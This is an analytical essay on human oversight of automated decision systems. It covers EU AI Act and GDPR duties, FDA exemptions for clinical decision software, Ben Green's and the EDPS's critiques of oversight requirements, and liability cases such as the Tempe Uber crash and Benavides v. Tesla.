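The second person catches fewer errors if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they err independently, only 1% get past both. But both are looking at the same lookalike, so the same resemblance may fool them both. If their errors had the "high" level of dependence in the nuclear industry's equations, 5.5% would get past both.

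Under Article 26, the hospital, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Auditors also look for competence and authority in a person who performs a control. They must then test whether the control works, but Article 26 does not require the hospital to measure how many errors its doctors catch.

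### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. As of December 2026, therefore, Articles 9, 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone.

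The rest of the Act mostly kept its timetable, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming Commission guidelines on the part of Article 9 that applies to companies already managing risks under other EU laws, such as makers of medical devices. These companies may combine their existing risk management with the process the Act requires.

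Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date from these requirements until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. If repairing a known defect required such a change, the repair would end the exemption.

### When a clinician's review takes software out of regulation

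In the United States, human review can determine whether the medical regulator examines software at all. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the legal definition of a medical device has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, interprets the four criteria that software must meet:

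1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

One of the FDA's examples resembles the discharge letter case. Software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers, by gathering possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions, is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device. The same program can therefore fall outside the FDA's device rules if a doctor is placed between it and the patient.

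To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software uses, how it works and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. The agency gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not adequately disclose which parts of the record it considered or what influenced its suggestions. Such a program remains a device because a doctor cannot review the basis for its suggestions.

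The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from the device requirements, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. The dividing line is unclear because the agency has still not defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

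These conditions concern whether a clinician *could* review the recommendation, and the FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability tests. The guidance describes automation bias and says urgency worsens it, but the physicians in Qazi's trial did much worse with flawed advice even though no patient was waiting. Transparency is also least useful against omissions, because a program that shows the chart entry behind every medicine it lists may show none for atenolol if it leaves that drug out.

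The exemption gives developers a good reason to explain their software. Lawyers in another National Law Review article advise those who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labelling and interfaces that support independent judgement, which would help doctors. But a developer who meets the criteria avoids FDA review without having to show that doctors catch the software's errors. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency revised the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment. Its commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation".

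### When a reviewer takes a decision out of data-protection law

European data-protection law gives organisations a similar reason to add a reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A bank's automated refusal of a loan is a typical case. The law allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by legislation. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

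If a bank employee reviews each refusal, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated, in which case the applicant loses these particular rights. If the employee only clicks "approve", the applicant is then worse off than with no reviewer, because they have had no real review and can no longer demand one.

Guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities says that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in making its own decision. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court was not persuaded that Uber's staff had done more than a symbolic review before the company deactivated drivers'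 accounts.

The AI Act mostly treats human oversight as an additional duty, not as grounds for exemption. But a system in one of the listed fields can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception. For other systems, the exception gives providers some reason to describe the system's work as preparatory even when the human assessor will in practice just accept its output.

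### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green (2021), who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that such requirements can do harm even when everyone obeys them.

1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors and know when to override it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
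3. The requirement nevertheless reassures officials, courts and the public, so agencies adopt flawed or controversial algorithms that they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits.
4. When an algorithm harms someone, the vendor and the agency can say that a person made the final decision, and the blame falls on the staff who used it.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a tool that neither they nor defendants could inspect, partly because judges kept discretion over the sentence. Eric Loomis had objected that the judge who sentenced him considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He could not examine how the program calculated the score because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The court ruled that judges could keep using such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence and judges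 received written warnings about the program's limits.

Much of the evidence in this field suggests that people are unreliable overseers, but it does not show that they always fail. The doctors in Yesil's paediatric trial, for example, removed most of the unsupported additions. Green still pointed to a lack of time in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), where he mentions that the people who oversee automated decisions about Gmail accounts have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

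It is harder to show that the requirement *causes* agencies to adopt bad algorithms, because that depends on what they would have done without it. An agency that could not cite human oversight might abandon the algorithm, improve it or run it without oversight. In the last case, any errors that overseers now catch would be missed.

Green wants to avoid that outcome by moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

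If a public hospital had to follow this procedure, it would test its doctors before introducing the letter-writing tool and publish how many errors of each type they missed. A public body could then ask why the hospital relied on doctors to catch omissions when they had caught only 10% of them in the test. This would make it much harder to treat a doctor's signature as a formality. The procedure would also take time and money, and elected councillors may not be able to judge the statistics. Green designed it for governments, so a private clinic would need a different independent reviewer.

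### Twelve assumptions that European regulators warn against

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a related criticism titled *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It sets out twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, most of them illustrated with a real case, but offers no legal interpretation.

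| Mistaken assumption | Case or study |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists' accuracy fell when an AI gave wrong suggestions |
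| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's reoffending scores |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Outside advisers to Ofqual, the exams regulator, could not change its grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled to override MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX |
| Operators have adequate means to override | Some managers at Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides |
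| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | Many oncologists could not confidently challenge IBM Watson's treatment advice |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a violence risk score |
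| Operators are able to do the task | Uber's safety operator in Tempe was watching a television programme |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff under volume targets sent out debt notices without proper review |

Several of these problems combined in the Polish case. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers at the job centres could change the result. The advisers formally had the authority that the AI Act will require, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the program. Some of their managers also feared scrutiny from above if advisers overrode it.

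The EDPS rejects using oversight as a compensating control for a system's shortcomings. It writes that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses", partly because organisations that count on people to catch errors may postpone testing and repairs. That warning is sound, and Article 9 addresses it by putting design first. But the EDPS's position is too strict as a universal rule. It would also forbid the airline's crew from flying lower when an air-conditioning pack is broken, and Article 14 itself provides for oversight of risks that remain after other measures.

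The cases were chosen to illustrate a point, so they cannot show how often oversight fails. Some are also weaker evidence than they seem. For example, Watson's best-known unsafe recommendation, which the press reported in 2018, was for a hypothetical patient.

### Operators who absorb the blame

Green's point about blame draws on the work of the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protecting the reputation of the technology and its maker.

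One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly an aircraft whose condition they did not understand, which they then stalled. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although flying with automation had given them little practice for this situation and they had to take over without warning. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Elish says that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is something people "do not do well".

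The prosecutions after the Tempe crash partly fit her account. In March 2019 the county prosecutor who reviewed Uber's role said she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. No court ruled on whether Uber was at fault, although the NTSB had found that the company's failings contributed to the crash.

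So only the operator was tried in a criminal court, and she was convicted. Elish's description of someone with little power to prevent the failure does not fit her well, because an attentive operator would probably have avoided the woman or hit her more slowly. Her guilt does not rule out Uber's. The case for blaming the company as well is that it could foresee that a bored operator would stop watching, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

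### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash between a driver and the maker of the system he was supposed to supervise, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

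The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that neither side materially disputed. McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that it was his job to react to stop signs. If he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He had also overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road by pressing the accelerator.

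Other facts counted against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. According to the manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere, including on this two-lane country road.

Tesla also had records showing that McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned it. He often restored Autopilot by stopping and shifting into Park and back into Drive. On the final trip, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla therefore had little reason to assume that he would watch the road, yet it did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

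It remains uncertain whether Autopilot made McGee less attentive. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash by blaming the driver, who had been drinking. In the Florida case, the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, and the judge let the jury decide whether the design was defective.

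In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla owes compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", but in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

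Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Otherwise, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports the appeal, lists the case as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

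If the verdict stands, a maker can be liable for relying on an overseer even when the overseer is mostly at fault. That would weaken the incentive Green describes, because blaming the overseer would no longer be enough to clear the maker. Boeing could not shift all the blame to the pilots either. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The outcome Elish describes is therefore a real danger, but it does not always happen. It is probably most likely when the injured person can't afford a lawsuit or the harm is too small to attract investigators.

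### What oversight can do besides catch errors

Some defenders of oversight accept that reviewers miss many errors but value it for other reasons, such as letting people contest decisions. For example, a woman may know that an algorithm stopped her benefits because it counted her brother's income as hers. If she can tell an official who has the power to restore the payments, the official learns a fact the algorithm lacked. The official then has good grounds for overruling the system and doesn't have to find the error unaided.

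This is a good reason to keep a human route of appeal, but a weak reason to release a system with a known defect. An appeal usually comes after the payments have stopped. It also helps only people who know that an algorithm was involved, suspect a mistake and have the energy to challenge it. A patient whose letter omits the instruction to stop atenolol has no reason to complain until taking both tablets has slowed their heart. Having a reviewer approve every case in advance does not provide an appeal either, and under the GDPR it may remove the right to one.

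Another argument for human oversight is that someone must be answerable for each decision. A named official can explain the decision to the person it affects, and a court can question that official. But this works only if the official understood the decision and could have changed it. Otherwise, signing off on it exposes the official to blame without making them morally responsible in the sense Sterz and colleagues describe. The manager who set the official's hourly quota of approvals often has more to explain.

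The most direct challenge to Green is that people may decide worse without the AI, so an algorithm with a poor overseer may still do less harm than an official working without one. Human decisions also contain errors and prejudice, as the unaided professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues showed, and busy doctors write flawed discharge letters. If an agency has to spend two years proving that its oversight works, citizens remain subject to the old procedure in the meantime.

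Green's procedure allows for this, because an agency could justify a new system partly by showing that the old decisions are worse. It would then have to compare the old and new decisions openly, including whom each harms. A new system can halve the total number of errors but concentrate the remaining ones on patients with unusual medication histories, who might reasonably object that nobody had consulted them.
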